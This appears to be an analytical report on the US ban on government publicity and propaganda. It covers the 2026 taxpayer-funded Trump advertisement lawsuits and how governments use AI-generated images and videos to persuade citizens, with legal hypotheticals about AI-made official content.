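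The five-year limit on prosecution has passed for the Thunderclap campaign of September 2014. For spending in the autumn of 2026, prosecutors could bring charges until the autumn of 2031, well into the next president's term. An official who spends money unlawfully for one president can't be sure that the next president's Justice Department will take the same view of it.

### The 2025 shutdown banners

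Agencies have become bolder about party politics than about hiding authorship. In the autumn of 2025, as Congress was about to miss its deadline to fund the government, the Department of Housing and Urban Development posted a message on its website blaming the "Radical Left" for the coming shutdown and the "massive pain" it would cause. Once the shutdown began, the department replaced this with a notice that the "Radical Left in Congress shut down the government" and that the department would use its available resources to help people in need.

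On 3 October, Common Cause (2025) asked GAO to investigate the department, separately from its complaint about SBA's automatic replies. It argued that the banners were purely partisan and that the department had therefore spent money that Congress had not provided. The complaint was plausible but not certain to succeed, because GAO defines partisan material narrowly. The later banner at least included some information about the department's services during the shutdown, while the earlier one only assigned blame. Whatever GAO concluded, the most it could do was ask the department to report on itself.

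The Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal agency, can do more to individuals. It enforces the Hatch Act, which limits federal employees' political activity, and can seek to have employees disciplined. It looked at the banners that many departments had posted and the out-of-office messages they had changed for furloughed staff. On 25 September, Newhouse (2026) reported in *Watchdog won't discipline agencies over partisan shutdown posts* that the office would not pursue discipline but had warned agencies against "derogatory" messaging. The warning came almost a year after the banners went up and days after the government signed a contract for a far larger campaign.

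GAO's position is less secure than it was when it ruled on Thunderclap. In the same week in September, Government Executive reported that the Trump administration had criticised GAO and that a bipartisan coalition wanted Congress, instead of the president, to appoint the next Comptroller General, who heads GAO. A president could weaken the ban without changing its wording by choosing a sympathetic Comptroller General, because much of the ban's meaning comes from GAO's opinions.

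### Twenty million dollars of advertisements for the president

The money for the 2026 campaign came from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which set aside funds for "commemorating efforts and events related to border security". Lawmakers had in mind things like memorials and award ceremonies, according to Raw Story's *'Doubtful' judge buries a bombshell in ruling on Trump's government-funded ads* (2026). On 19 September Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), asked to raise its budget for this purpose from $500,000 to $20.5 million. The White House's Office of Management and Budget agreed the same day. The next day, six weeks before the midterm elections, DHS signed a $20 million contract to broadcast advertisements about President Trump nationwide.

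In one of the first advertisements, a singer repeated "love me" over pictures of the president. Another, "Final Battle", showed him walking down a hallway and promising to "demolish the 'deep state'". The Democratic National Committee (DNC) said it was almost identical to an advertisement from his 2024 campaign, except that it closed with "Paid for by the U.S. Government" instead of the campaign's logo. The advertisements ran on Fox News, CNN and ABC and during football games. PBS News' *Homeland Security spending $20M in taxpayer funds for pro-Trump ads* (2026) described criticism from Republicans as well as Democrats. The White House called the advertisements public service announcements like those of earlier administrations.

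The government spent most of the campaign's money quickly. The plaintiffs in the New York lawsuit counted 13,972 airings at an estimated cost of $12.6 million, or about $900 each, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Common Cause v. Department of Homeland Security* (2026). On 5 October Trump said he would cover the cost himself, but the government's advertisements ran for another week.

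### The New York lawsuit

Common Cause (2026) sued in the federal court for the Southern District of New York on 7 October. Its fellow plaintiffs were a union of building workers, the union's political action committee and Robert Hunter, a Democrat and self-described democratic socialist running for the Alabama House of Representatives. They sued DHS, the Office of Management and Budget, the Executive Office of the President and the officials who led them, but not Trump.

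The plaintiffs' main argument was that Congress had given the money for commemorations and the administration had spent it on something else. This argument did not depend on the propaganda rider. They also argued that the advertisements were personal publicity and political propaganda, which the rider forbids. They brought these claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge unlawful decisions by federal agencies, and added a Fifth Amendment claim. The rider's main weakness is that it does not mention private lawsuits, but under the Act a court can set aside an agency's action for breaking any law that binds the agency.

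DHS's lawyers responded on 10 October without defending the advertisements. Hausmann, in *Trump propaganda ads funded by taxpayers to stop, DHS says*, reported that the department promised to end the broadcasts the next day, buy no more airtime and release the unspent money. It also argued that the plaintiffs lacked standing, which requires people who sue to show a concrete injury of their own. Paying taxes is not usually enough to sue over government spending in federal court. DHS said the plaintiffs had not shown such an injury because they were not competing "in the same arena" as Trump.

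DHS was right that Trump was not on the ballot in 2026, and Hunter was running for a state legislature. The plaintiffs replied that Trump had told voters to "pretend I'm on the ballot", and the advertisements attacked socialism weeks before an election in which a socialist was running. The union's committee was better placed than most plaintiffs because it spends its own money on persuading voters, and could argue that the government was spending millions to persuade the same voters of the opposite.

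Judge Jennifer Rochon accepted that the plaintiffs had standing and issued a temporary restraining order on the evening of Sunday 11 October. The four-page order barred DHS from using the money to create or distribute the challenged advertisements, required it to cancel the airtime it had already reserved, and gave it 24 hours to confirm compliance. The order was to last 14 days unless she extended it. Hutzler (2026) gives the fullest account of it in *Trump's taxpayer-funded propaganda ads halted by federal judge*.

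Rochon rejected the argument that DHS's promise to stop had made the case moot, leaving nothing to decide. A court that accepted such promises too easily would let an agency run an unlawful campaign until someone sued and then resume it. She found that the plaintiffs were likely to win on their claims that the spending exceeded what Congress had authorised and broke the restrictions on publicity and propaganda. She also found that they would suffer harm a later ruling could not repair. She said a full opinion would follow.

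Campaign Legal Center (2026), whose sister organisation represents the plaintiffs, noted that the administration had not disputed at this stage that the advertisements were illegal. When Rochon asked both sides for information at a conference two days before the order, the government had none to offer. The order is weak authority for later cases because Rochon reached it in four days and the government barely argued the merits. It did stop the advertisements, though it may not have done so at once, since some appear to have run past the deadline.

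### Where Rochon drew the line

The plaintiffs then asked Rochon to order at least 13 advertisements removed, including videos on the government's websites and social media accounts. After a hearing on 30 October she ordered the government to take down three, which she called "purely partisan" and likely to breach the ban. Mollman (2026), in *Biden-appointed judge blocks Trump ads days before midterms*, described them:

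- In "$5,000 to Americans", Trump spoke from the Oval Office and told viewers that a Democratic victory would bring an economic depression and a Republican one would put $5,000 in each of their pockets. Rochon said that the government was asking voters directly "to support one political party over another".
- "Every Democrat Voted Against No Tax on Tips" showed Democratic lawmakers, some of them running for re-election, and attacked their votes. Rochon called it a "classic partisan advertisement".
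- "The Cost of Socialism" criticised candidates linked to the Democratic Socialists of America and, in her view, urged voters to avoid them.

The judge left the other advertisements up. Neumeister and Swenson (2026), in *Judge orders 3 taxpayer-funded Trump administration ads to be pulled*, reported that she cited GAO's view that a president's office may inform the public about its policies, justify them and answer attacks on them. She expected the government to win eventually on many of the advertisements and thought the plaintiffs' request was too broad. GAO has applied the partisan category in much the same way since the 1960s. A publicly funded video that praises the president can survive if it is about his policies, and the government more or less has to tell people how to vote before it loses.

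Rochon also ordered the government to cancel any plans to distribute the three videos through authorised third parties, including MAGA Inc., the president's main super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums). Government lawyers asked her that night to leave the super PAC out, arguing that it was not a party to the case and that the government did not control it. This was the closest the lawsuit came to the question of a hidden source. If a private committee had broadcast, under only its own name, a video that government staff had written, it would have been a conduit, and viewers would not have known who wrote the video.

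On 20 November, more than two weeks after the election, Rochon declined to impose a long-term ban, as WDBO's *Judge declines long-term ban on Trump's taxpayer-funded ads* (2026) reported.

### The Democrats' case in Washington

The DNC brought a parallel case in Washington, one of three lawsuits over the advertisements. On 28 October Judge Loren AliKhan froze the $20 million and barred the government from airing five of the ads. She based her order on the rider. Law360's *DC Judge Finds Trump Ads Likely Broke Propaganda Ban* reports that she found the DNC likely to succeed on its claim that the spending violated the ban on propaganda. Because the money came from the 2025 tax and spending law, her finding supports Protect Democracy's argument that the rider covers money from outside the yearly funding bills, though she did not need to say so explicitly.

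On 25 November, in a 25-page ruling (Dixon, 2026, *Democrats Lose Bid to Block Taxpayer-Funded Pro-Trump Ads*), AliKhan refused to replace her temporary order with a preliminary injunction, which would have lasted until the court decided the whole case. A preliminary injunction requires a threat of harm that the final judgment could not repair. The DNC pointed to runoff elections in December and to the 2028 presidential race, which it said had already begun. AliKhan answered that this reasoning would let the party seek "preliminary relief in perpetuity", because there is always an election somewhere in the country (Swenson and Bedayn, 2026, *Judge declines to issue a long-term ban on taxpayer-funded, pro-Trump ads*).

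Raw Story quotes AliKhan as writing that her opinion should not be read to "cast doubt on the DNC's likelihood of success on the merits". An earlier version of the same Associated Press report, published by ABC News (2026), wrongly said she had found that the DNC was unlikely to win. She did say that the case would look different if an advertisement had attacked a particular candidate, or if there were evidence that the government had meant to sway a particular election.

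The most important remaining dispute concerns salaries. The administration argued that the time White House staff spent making the advertisements could not violate federal spending laws, and AliKhan called herself "doubtful". GAO has always counted staff time, which was nearly the whole cost in the Thunderclap case. If a court accepted the administration's argument, the ban would not limit what White House staff wrote and posted themselves, and would apply only once someone bought airtime or hired a contractor. It would then do very little to restrict text campaigns, which cost almost nothing to distribute. The parties must propose next steps by 9 December.

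GAO may also rule on the advertisements, which Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, referred to it. If GAO found against the administration, OLC's old disagreement with GAO would not help much, because OLC has called the rules on self-praise and partisan material reasonable and valid readings of the rider. The officials involved would need a new legal opinion or a good argument about the facts.

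### Earlier court rulings on the rider

Courts had rarely considered the rider in the 75 years before these cases. When OLC's lawyers looked for court decisions in 2004, they cited two, both from the federal appeals court in Washington. In 1981, in a case brought by a union of Treasury employees, the court remarked that such clauses were meant to curb "bureaucratic aggrandizement at the taxpayers' expense". In 1988, in a case between the local branch of Common Cause and the city's government, it held that the city's printing of pamphlets, flyers and posters for a local ballot initiative campaign was publicity or propaganda under the spending law in question. The orders of October 2026 are probably the first in which a court has stopped a federal agency's own publicity campaign under the government-wide rider.

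The orders are temporary, and neither judge has reached a final judgment. They stop future spending but do not recover money already spent, and by the plaintiffs' estimate well over half of the $20 million was gone when they were issued.

### Why a covert campaign would be harder to sue over

The 2026 advertisements were not covert, because each television ad ended by telling viewers that the government had paid for it, and the three online videos were posted on official accounts. The judges therefore did not have to decide who a target audience is, what counts as disclosure, or whether a message must advocate something. They applied the rules on partisan material, which an agency can break even when it identifies itself as the source. GAO and OLC are still the only bodies with a developed view on covert propaganda, and they disagree.

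The open label also made the lawsuits possible. Common Cause quoted "Paid for by the U.S. Government" on the first page of its argument, and nobody had to prove who was behind the advertisements. The plaintiffs sued 17 days after DHS signed the contract. By contrast, the State Department's covert articles on Nicaragua began appearing in March 1985, and GAO did not rule on them until September 1987, after it had obtained a memo that the department had classified. Someone who discovers a campaign two and a half years later has no broadcast left to stop, and AliKhan's reasoning suggests that a judge would refuse an injunction.

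Even if a covert campaign were discovered promptly, standing to sue would be a problem. The plaintiffs in New York could say that they were competing with the government for the same voters, but a covert campaign for a clean water rule or a new drug benefit has no opposing candidate. Someone who read a friend's Thunderclap post and later learned that EPA had written it would have to show a court how two sentences about clean water had injured her. She might say that the government had deceived her, but the rider is a condition on the money Congress appropriates and gives readers no right to know a message's source. A farm group fighting the water rule might do better if it could show that the campaign had tilted the public comments against it, though it would still have to find out about the campaign in time.

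## How are democratic governments using AI to persuade their own citizens?

In 2025 and 2026 the American government published AI-made images and videos about its policies and its opponents, nearly always under its own name. The best-documented cases come from the official accounts of the White House and several departments, and from President Trump's personal account on Truth Social, the social network his media company owns. Readers can see who runs these accounts, so most of the posts raise no question of covert propaganda. A few, however, hid the fact that software had made or altered the picture.

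Hiding the use of AI is easy to confuse with hiding the sponsor. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections, including fact-checkers, journalists, political consultants and influencers. It sorts AI portrayals of politicians by whether the use of AI was obvious or hidden, and by whether the portrayal promoted or attacked the politician. An obvious use may carry no AI label, because a cartoonish style often makes the use of AI clear. A hidden use, in the paper's sense, conceals the use of AI but may still name the sponsor.

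### Cartoons on official accounts

Tuquero (2025), in *The AI president*, an analysis for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, counted at least 14 posts involving AI on the White House's X account between Trump's return to office in January 2025 and late October. Index on Censorship's *Memes* (2025) collected examples from other departments too. Some of the dated ones are:

| Date | Official X account | What it posted | Reported by |
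|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | White House | Trump and Vice President Vance as heroes in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, with a quotation from Vance on deportations | Index on Censorship |
| May 2025 | White House | Trump in the robes of a pope, less than two weeks after Pope Francis died | Tuquero |
| June 2025 | Homeland Security | Alligators in immigration officers' caps outside a prison, to promote a detention centre in Florida | Index on Censorship |
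| July 2025 | White House | A photograph of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman, altered so that he seems to cry | Index on Censorship |
| August 2025 | Labor Department | A mock-vintage poster of a strong worker, with a link to the government's apprenticeship programme | Index on Censorship |

Neither article mentions an AI label on any of these posts or identifies who made them. Trump said somebody else had made the pope picture "in fun". Most of the images, such as the alligator in a cap, hardly needed a label because they were obviously not news photographs. The Gomez picture is a harder case because it started as a real photograph of him. The White House posted it after he criticised immigration raids on farms, with a caption calling him "Cryin' Jimmy", which hinted at mockery.

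In July 2026, the White House posted an AI parody of the cartoon series *Rick and Morty* featuring Trump. According to Euronews' *White House's AI-generated Rick and Morty parody sparks huge backlash* (2026), critics included Marjorie Taylor Greene, a former congresswoman and former Trump ally, who complained that people couldn't afford petrol or groceries.

Officials have defended such posts as jokes. In July 2025 the White House wrote on X that nothing in the Constitution forbids it from posting "banger memes". Katherine Ognyanova, a communication researcher at Rutgers University, told Tuquero that the videos "make a splash" and that the president can call them parody if anyone asks. Similarly, Daepp and colleagues found that Indian image-makers often made their use of AI obvious to lower the risk of a lawsuit or a damaged reputation.

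An obviously fake picture can still persuade people. Ritwick Shrivastav, an Indian political consultant, told the researchers that his team had made a candidate's picture "more cartoony" so that viewers would know it was artificial. He thought it still delivered its message because its intended audience did not care whether it was real. This is his judgement of his own work, not a measurement of its effect, but it explains why a government would use pictures that fool nobody.

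### The president's personal account

Trump's own account carries more AI material than the White House's. Tuquero counted 36 AI posts there over the same nine months, of which 21 glorified Trump or his administration, 12 degraded his opponents and three pushed a position on an issue. A later Financial Times count, published in The Irish Times' *Inside Donald Trump's AI slopaganda machine* (2026), found at least 75 between January and late May 2026, using a method it described as conservative. Trump posted more than 2,700 times over those months, so the AI posts it identified made up less than 3% of the total. They tend to come in bursts. Fifty-seven appeared in the first three weeks of May, compared with eight in all of April. On 9 May he posted a series within about 16 minutes, including burning warships, a cage fight on the White House lawn and the governor of Illinois surrounded by fast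 food.

Much of this material starts with private people. Michigan Public's *Trump's Truth Social lays bare narrow obsessions of an extremely online president* (2026) reported that reshared social media posts were the largest category of Trump's posts in the first four months of 2026, at just under a quarter. The videos he shared near the end of his first term came mostly from the White House or from Fox News and similar outlets, but many are now made by amateurs or generated with AI. For example, *Trump shares animated AI video saying “Michelle Obama is a man”* (Gibbs, 9 November 2026) described a cartoon in which fighters attack reporters at a White House briefing and one of them makes that false claim about the former first lady. An X user calling himself DrClownPhD made it.

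When Trump reposts a supporter's cartoon, a citizen makes the message and the president delivers it, which is the reverse of the Thunderclap arrangement. Readers know that Trump chose to share it, even if they can't always tell who made it.

The account is nominally personal but is often used for official business. The White House describes it as a place where Trump "communicates directly and authentically with the American people and the world". The Financial Times could not establish how much of it he writes himself. His executive assistant, Natalie Harp, often brings him printed drafts of posts, some repurposed from other accounts. If federal employees prepare the posts, they do so on federal salaries, which is the dispute Judge AliKhan left open in November. The two channels also share content, including the pope picture and a September 2025 deepfake video that put Hakeem Jeffries, the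 Democratic leader in the House, in a sombrero. Trump's followers reshared the video 19,400 times, more than any of his earlier AI posts.

Some posts on the account have been realistic. In September 2025 Trump shared a fake Fox News segment in which he appeared to promote "medbeds", imaginary beds that are supposed to cure diseases, and later deleted it. In October 2026 he posted before-and-after photographs of a White House column to show off its restoration. The "after" picture appears to be an AI edit of the "before" one. gen-ai.news' *Trump posts AI-edited photo to brag about White House restoration work* (2026) reported that Google's detection tool flagged it as made or edited with OpenAI's software, and that Reddit users noticed a different number of steps on each side of the column. Under Daepp and colleagues' scheme, the column post is hidden and promotional. It is a more ordinary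 kind of deception than the cartoons because it offers false evidence that the government has done a job.

AI also lets officials dismiss real evidence as fake. On 2 September 2025 a reporter asked Trump about a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window, and he said it was AI-generated. A White House official had told Time magazine that it showed a contractor doing maintenance. "If something happens really bad, just blame AI," Trump said at the same press conference.

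### The altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong

The clearest case of hidden AI use on an official account occurred on 22 January 2026. Federal authorities had arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest at a church in Saint Paul, Minnesota, where a local immigration official is a pastor. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a photograph of the arrest in which Levy Armstrong looked composed. About half an hour later, the White House's X account posted the same scene with her face in tears and text calling her a "far-left agitator".

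The Intercept searched for earlier copies of the altered photo and found none, so the White House was apparently the first to publish it (*White House Doctored Photo With AI*, 2026). The image had no watermark or other sign of alteration, according to NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*. Agence France-Presse reported that the White House had not disclosed the change and acknowledged it only indirectly, when its deputy communications director, Kaelan Dorr, answered critics with "The memes will continue" (*White House X account alters protester photo to add tears*, Khaleej Times, 2026). The next day, Levy Armstrong released her own video of the arrest (Fortune, 2026).

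The original photograph is public, so nobody disputes that someone altered it, but it remains uncertain which software they used. Google's AI tools put an invisible mark in the images they produce, which its SynthID program can read. The Intercept's first SynthID test indicated that Google's tools had altered the photograph. A later test wrongly identified the same image as authentic, and Google could not explain the discrepancy. A viewer who relied on the detector could have become more convinced that the altered image was real.

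The White House defended the image as a meme, like the earlier cartoons. David Rand, an information scientist at Cornell University, told Huamani (2026), in *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’*, that this defence looked like an attempt to pass the image off as a joke, and that its purpose was "much more ambiguous" than the cartoons'. Zach Henry, a Republican consultant who praised the White House's social media team, said that people who live online would recognise a meme at once, but their grandparents might not understand it and would ask about it "because it looks real".

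The woman in the picture was also facing federal charges. Jeffrey Lichtman, a defence lawyer, told The Intercept that the picture made her look weak and that some people might read this as guilt. Ron Kuby, another defence lawyer, expected that a judge would neither dismiss the case nor impose a meaningful sanction. The ban on covert propaganda does not help her either, because the White House posted the picture under its own name.

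People could compare the fake Levy Armstrong and column pictures with genuine photographs, which Noem had posted in one case and Trump in the other. An altered picture with no published original would be much harder to catch, so we should be cautious about estimating how many others there are.

### Homeland Security's video generators

Days after the arrest, the Department of Homeland Security disclosed that it had the tools to make such content in quantity. Its inventory of commercial AI products, published in late January 2026, lists Google's Veo 3 video generator, Google's film-making tool Flow and Adobe's Firefly for editing images, videos "or other public affairs materials using AI". The department reported having between 100 and 1,000 licences. Government Technology's *DHS Using Google and Adobe AI to Make Videos*, which reprints a report from MIT Technology Review, called this the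 first concrete evidence that the department used such generators for content it shared with the public. According to an earlier inventory, DHS (2025), staff were already allowed to use commercial image generators in their "day-to-day work".

The disclosure came while immigration agencies were flooding social media with posts supporting mass deportation, including recruitment advertisements and the faces of people they had arrested. Some of the videos look AI-made, but the inventory doesn't link any tool to a particular video, and outsiders can't do so either. Adobe lets users label a file as AI-made, but the label can be lost when the file is uploaded to another site. The posts name the agencies, as did the department's $20 million of television advertisements for Trump later in the year.

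### What the federal inventories count

US federal agencies must publish yearly lists of their AI uses, which seem the obvious place to look for AI persuasion. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) compared the lists of 11 agencies and found that generative AI uses rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, while all AI uses rose from 571 to 1,110. But 84 of the 282 had got no further than a documented need, and 75 were still being bought or developed.

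Very little of this is visibly about persuasion. Agencies sorted their 2024 entries into 11 topics, such as transportation and health, none of which covers influencing the public. Internal support accounted for 61% of the generative uses, government services for 15% and health for 9%. Persuasive work could fall under the first two, since internal support includes improving written communications and government services includes communications with the public. But government services has only about 42 entries, and most of them probably involve benefits and customer service.

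The newer lists cover all kinds of AI and don't separate out generative AI. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gave the 2025 total as 3,611, up 105% from 1,757 the year before. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) put the increase at 69%. The two differ because Brookings started from a higher 2024 total, which its percentages imply was a little over 2,100. Part of the growth comes from changes in reporting. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* noted that NASA went from 18 entries to 425 because it started to include research uses, without any major change in what it did. The lists omit the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

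The AI uses that US federal agencies listed in 2025 were typically for identifying text, analysing data, summarising documents and running chatbots, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Of the listed uses, 1,818 were deployed or on trial. Homeland Security listed its video generators separately, among commercial products, and only some agencies published that second list.

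Even a complete inventory of AI tools would be a poor guide to how much persuasion agencies produce with them, because it counts tools, not messages. One entry for a video generator can cover one clip or thousands. General-purpose chatbots leave a bigger gap. An official at the White House budget office said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the large agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. Any of those employees can use it to write a press release, or a letter to the editor from an invented citizen, and the inventory will not change.

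### Israel, India and the problem of parties

Reports from other democracies more often concern parties and candidates than governments. In one government example, the Israeli prime minister's official X account posted an AI image on 9 October 2025 of Benjamin Netanyahu beside Trump, who was wearing a Nobel Peace Prize medal he had not won. The image was promotional and its source was open, and Tuquero mentions no AI label. It seems to have been meant for Trump at least as much as for Israelis, so it is a weak example of a government persuading its own citizens. Trump reshared it on Truth Social, where it received 31,000 likes.

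India has far more AI-made political material, but Daepp and colleagues traced it to campaigns, consultants and influencers. Candidates authorised AI copies of their own voices to send voters holiday greetings, and campaign teams dubbed speeches into other languages. The researchers class these as hidden because they sound genuine, and as promotional because the politician has approved them. Influencers used AI to depict Prime Minister Narendra Modi with religious imagery and a rapper's dance moves. Modi was both head of government and a candidate, so a flattering video of him helped the government as well as his party. A law about public money would cover such a video only if a ministry had paid for it.

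*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) uses detection software to estimate how much AI-made content American candidates and their campaigns post, and examines whether state laws affect the amount. Researchers could use the same method on government accounts to help find unlabelled AI content, though it couldn't show who was behind an anonymous account.

### Whether anyone has proved a covert campaign

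As of early December 2026, no court, auditor or journalist appears to have proved that a democratic government used AI to persuade its own citizens while hiding its role. The episodes above are either openly official or come from a president's or prime minister's known account.

The most suggestive case is far from proven. In April 2026 The New York Times reported, in *Hundreds of Fake Pro-Trump Avatars Emerge on Social Media*, on accounts whose AI-generated influencers look like ordinary but very attractive people and post rapidly about the "radical left" and "America First". Trump has reposted content from at least one of them, which shows that he or his staff liked a post, but not that anyone in government made it. The accounts could belong to a campaign group, a foreign operation or people seeking advertising money. In both countries they studied, Daepp and colleagues found content farms,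 which build audiences to earn money from advertisements or to sell to someone else.

The lack of a proven case is weak evidence that none exists. Investigators have often uncovered covert propaganda through documents such as the State Department's memo on Nicaragua and Armstrong Williams's contract. An official with a chatbot needs no ghostwriter or new contract. AI-written posts are also harder to spot than Thunderclap's identical ones. An Indian influencer told the researchers that ChatGPT's captions varied enough to keep fact-checkers from recognising paid posts. Daepp and colleagues call this technique AIPasta, after the older habit of copying and pasting one message many times. The people who used it in India still paid humans to post, so there are at least some witnesses.

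Governments may mostly use AI openly because they have reputations to protect. In India, the creators who avoided deception were those with a reputation to lose, and a government department has one too, along with a budget and a legislature watching it. That would explain why official accounts mostly post obvious cartoons, although the Levy Armstrong photograph suggests that the White House did not expect serious consequences. Daepp and colleagues found that concern for reputation did little to restrain people who could discard an account and open another, and a covert campaign would use such disposable accounts. Governments' ability to run one is not in doubt, since the American military has sought AI tools for influencing audiences abroad.

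## Does it matter under the ban that a machine made the message?

GAO's test for covert propaganda is whether the people a message is meant for can tell that an agency is behind it, regardless of who or what wrote it. The health department broke no rule when a contractor ghostwrote an article for one of its officials to sign, and the same would be true if a chatbot had drafted it.

GAO does not appear to have ruled on AI-made material yet, but it has refused to relax the spending rules for earlier technology. In its 2015 decision on EPA's web links, GAO wrote that the ease and innovation of the internet "do not obviate established restrictions on the use of appropriations".

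Using a model to write a post should not excuse an agency from the ban. GAO describes the violation as hiding the agency's role "in creating the material", so a government lawyer could argue that the model created the post and the agency merely published it. But an official has to request the post and decide to use it, and federal money pays for the official's time. GAO has also treated the work of hired firms as the agency's own, even when a subcontractor wrote the script. The argument is even weaker under the 2005 rule on ready-made news, which applies to any story that an agency "prepared or funded".

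### Source, maker and events

A viewer of a government video might want to know which body is behind it, whether software made it, and whether the events in it took place. Suppose the Department of Transportation posts a clip showing a repaired bridge. The viewer can't tell from the department's name or an AI label whether the bridge was repaired, because the department could have used AI to depict a bridge it did repair, or filmed a different bridge.

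The rider covers only the source and does not mention how an agency makes its material. The department complies by putting its name where viewers can see it, whatever condition the bridge is in. An AI label cannot replace that attribution. If the department posted the clip anonymously with the words "made with AI", the post would break the ban because viewers still would not know it came from the department.

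### A press release drafted by a chatbot

Suppose the Agriculture Department has a chatbot draft a press release from its crop insurance figures, an official corrects the draft, and the department sends it to reporters on its letterhead. This is lawful. The lack of an AI label matters little to reporters, because the department is as responsible for the release as it would be if a junior press officer had drafted it.

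The department could violate the ban by changing the release's form, because GAO treats finished stories differently from press releases. The same chatbot can turn the release into a finished article in seconds, with a gap for a local reporter's byline. If the department sent that article to small newspapers without disclosing in the text that it was the source, it would repeat what SBA did with its editorials in 1986 and plausibly break the 2005 rule as well.

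### An invented citizen in a signed video

Suppose SBA publishes a video in which Maria, an Ohio bakery owner, describes how a government loan saved her business. SBA's logo stays on the screen throughout. Maria does not exist; software generated her face, voice and story.

GAO would probably not call the SBA video covert propaganda, because viewers can see that SBA made it. GAO allowed Medicare to use an actor in advertisements that identified Medicare as the source. A critic could answer that the ban also concerns false identities. Protect Democracy includes "misleading the public as to the material's origin" in its summary of the covert category, and viewers would think that the story originated with Maria. In the Medicare ruling, quoted in the Justice Department's 2004 opinion, GAO objected both that the stories came from "individuals purporting to be reporters" and that viewers did not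 know the source. But GAO also said that the content of those stories, which presumably included the narrators' sign-offs, would have been lawful if viewers had known the source. By that reasoning, the Maria video is lawful too.

Maria is nevertheless more deceptive than an ordinary testimonial. Viewers of a real testimonial know that the agency picked a happy customer, but they can still infer that it has at least one. Maria doesn't support even that inference, because SBA could have generated her before it approved a single loan. The risk depends on whether viewers think the character is a real person describing their own experience. IBTimes UK's *DHS Uses AI to Craft Deportation Videos* mentions an AI-generated Santa Claus that the immigration authorities used to urge people to leave the country, and nobody would think that of him. A private lender that invented Maria would risk breaking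 a 2024 Federal Trade Commission rule against testimonials from people who do not exist, but that rule applies to businesses, not federal agencies.

SBA would lose its protection if it cut a 15-second clip of Maria without the logo and asked supporters to share it. The supporters would then be passing on SBA's message, and their friends would see a baker with no sign that the agency was behind the clip.

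### A realistic fake on an official account

Suppose Homeland Security's official account posts lifelike AI-made footage of a crowd stoning immigration officers outside a named courthouse, though the street was empty that day. A second AI-made clip shows an opposition senator cheering the crowd on. Neither clip is covert propaganda, because the department posted both under its own name.

Sharing alone would not make the clips covert, since a shared post normally shows the original account. But people also download videos and reupload them without the original account's name, and GAO would then have to ask whether the department had designed the clip to spread that way. An unbranded file that came with a request to share it would be strong evidence that the department had.

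### An AI presenter for local television

Finally, suppose the health department generates a 90-second report on a new vaccine, with a synthetic presenter at a synthetic clinic, and sends it to television stations with an introduction for the anchor to read. This would resemble the Medicare package of 2004, with a synthetic presenter in place of Karen Ryan. GAO's ruling on that package cited an estimate that between 78 and 100 percent of television stations used material from video news releases.

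The 2005 rule applies to the report because Congress did not require a prepackaged news story to have a human narrator. The department would still have to identify itself inside the story. The presenter could satisfy the rule by saying, "The Department of Health and Human Services prepared this report," although viewers might still think that a reporter had visited a real clinic. A caption reading "AI-generated presenter" would not satisfy the rule, because it does not name the department. An invisible watermark would not satisfy it either, because viewers could not read it.

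### Can the other categories catch a signed fake?

The bans on self-praise and on purely partisan material apply to signed messages, so they cover some fakes that the covert category misses. They prohibit those messages for their self-praise or partisanship, whether or not they are fake.

If Homeland Security generated a video of its secretary carrying a child out of a flood that the secretary never visited, GAO could well find an obvious purpose of puffery. GAO would object to glorifying an official, and it would object equally if the department filmed a real rescue and edited it to the same effect. Maria would probably pass, since she praises the loans and GAO lets agencies advertise the benefits of their programmes.

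The partisan category is harder to predict. The courthouse footage would fall outside it, because the footage is connected to Homeland Security's work protecting immigration officers. Adding the senator makes the footage more political but does not remove that connection.

A pending GAO review could clarify how much official content a political message needs to comply with the ban. In March, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote that GAO was already reviewing one partisan video from the Department of Homeland Security, and asked it to add another. The second video, from the Transportation Security Administration, blamed long airport security waits on "the ongoing Democrat shutdown". Wait times are part of the agency's work, so a ruling against the video would suggest that including a little official information is not enough.

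If the senator were standing for re-election and the department posted the clip in October, the ban would probably cover it as material designed to help a party or a candidate. Lawyers made similar arguments about the $20 million of advertisements for President Trump, which identified the government as their sponsor. Bauer (2026) argued in *The Illegality of Trump's Taxpayer-Funded "Public Service Announcements"* that they were illegal despite the disclaimer, and Gore, Farley and Robertson (2026) reported in *Experts Question the White House's Defense of Taxpayer-Funded Ads* that other legal experts shared that concern. The argument did not depend on whether the pictures were genuine. An agency that keeps its fakes tied to a policy and away from candidates therefore runs little risk under either category.

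### Is the agency's name enough?

The best reason to think that naming the agency is not enough is that the name helps people discount the agency's opinions, but a photograph or video persuades by appearing to record something. Viewers who distrust everything Homeland Security says about immigrants might still believe an AI-made video of a crowd throwing stones. Posting it from the official account could even make it more convincing, since people expect the government to know what happened outside its own buildings. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who wants labels on official AI content, warned in a statement from his office that agencies could use AI to "purposefully or inadvertently mislead the American public".

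On the other side, governments have long staged things. Wartime posters showed invented workers, and recruitment films used actors. As long as the government signs its work, voters know whom to blame and journalists whom to question. Nekima Levy Armstrong, for example, could answer the White House's altered photograph of her with her own video. An AI label would also be a poor guide to honesty. An accurate flood warning would carry one if software had dubbed it into Vietnamese, while footage of a riot staged with actors would not. If agencies come to use AI for most of what they publish, people will see the label so often that they stop noticing it.

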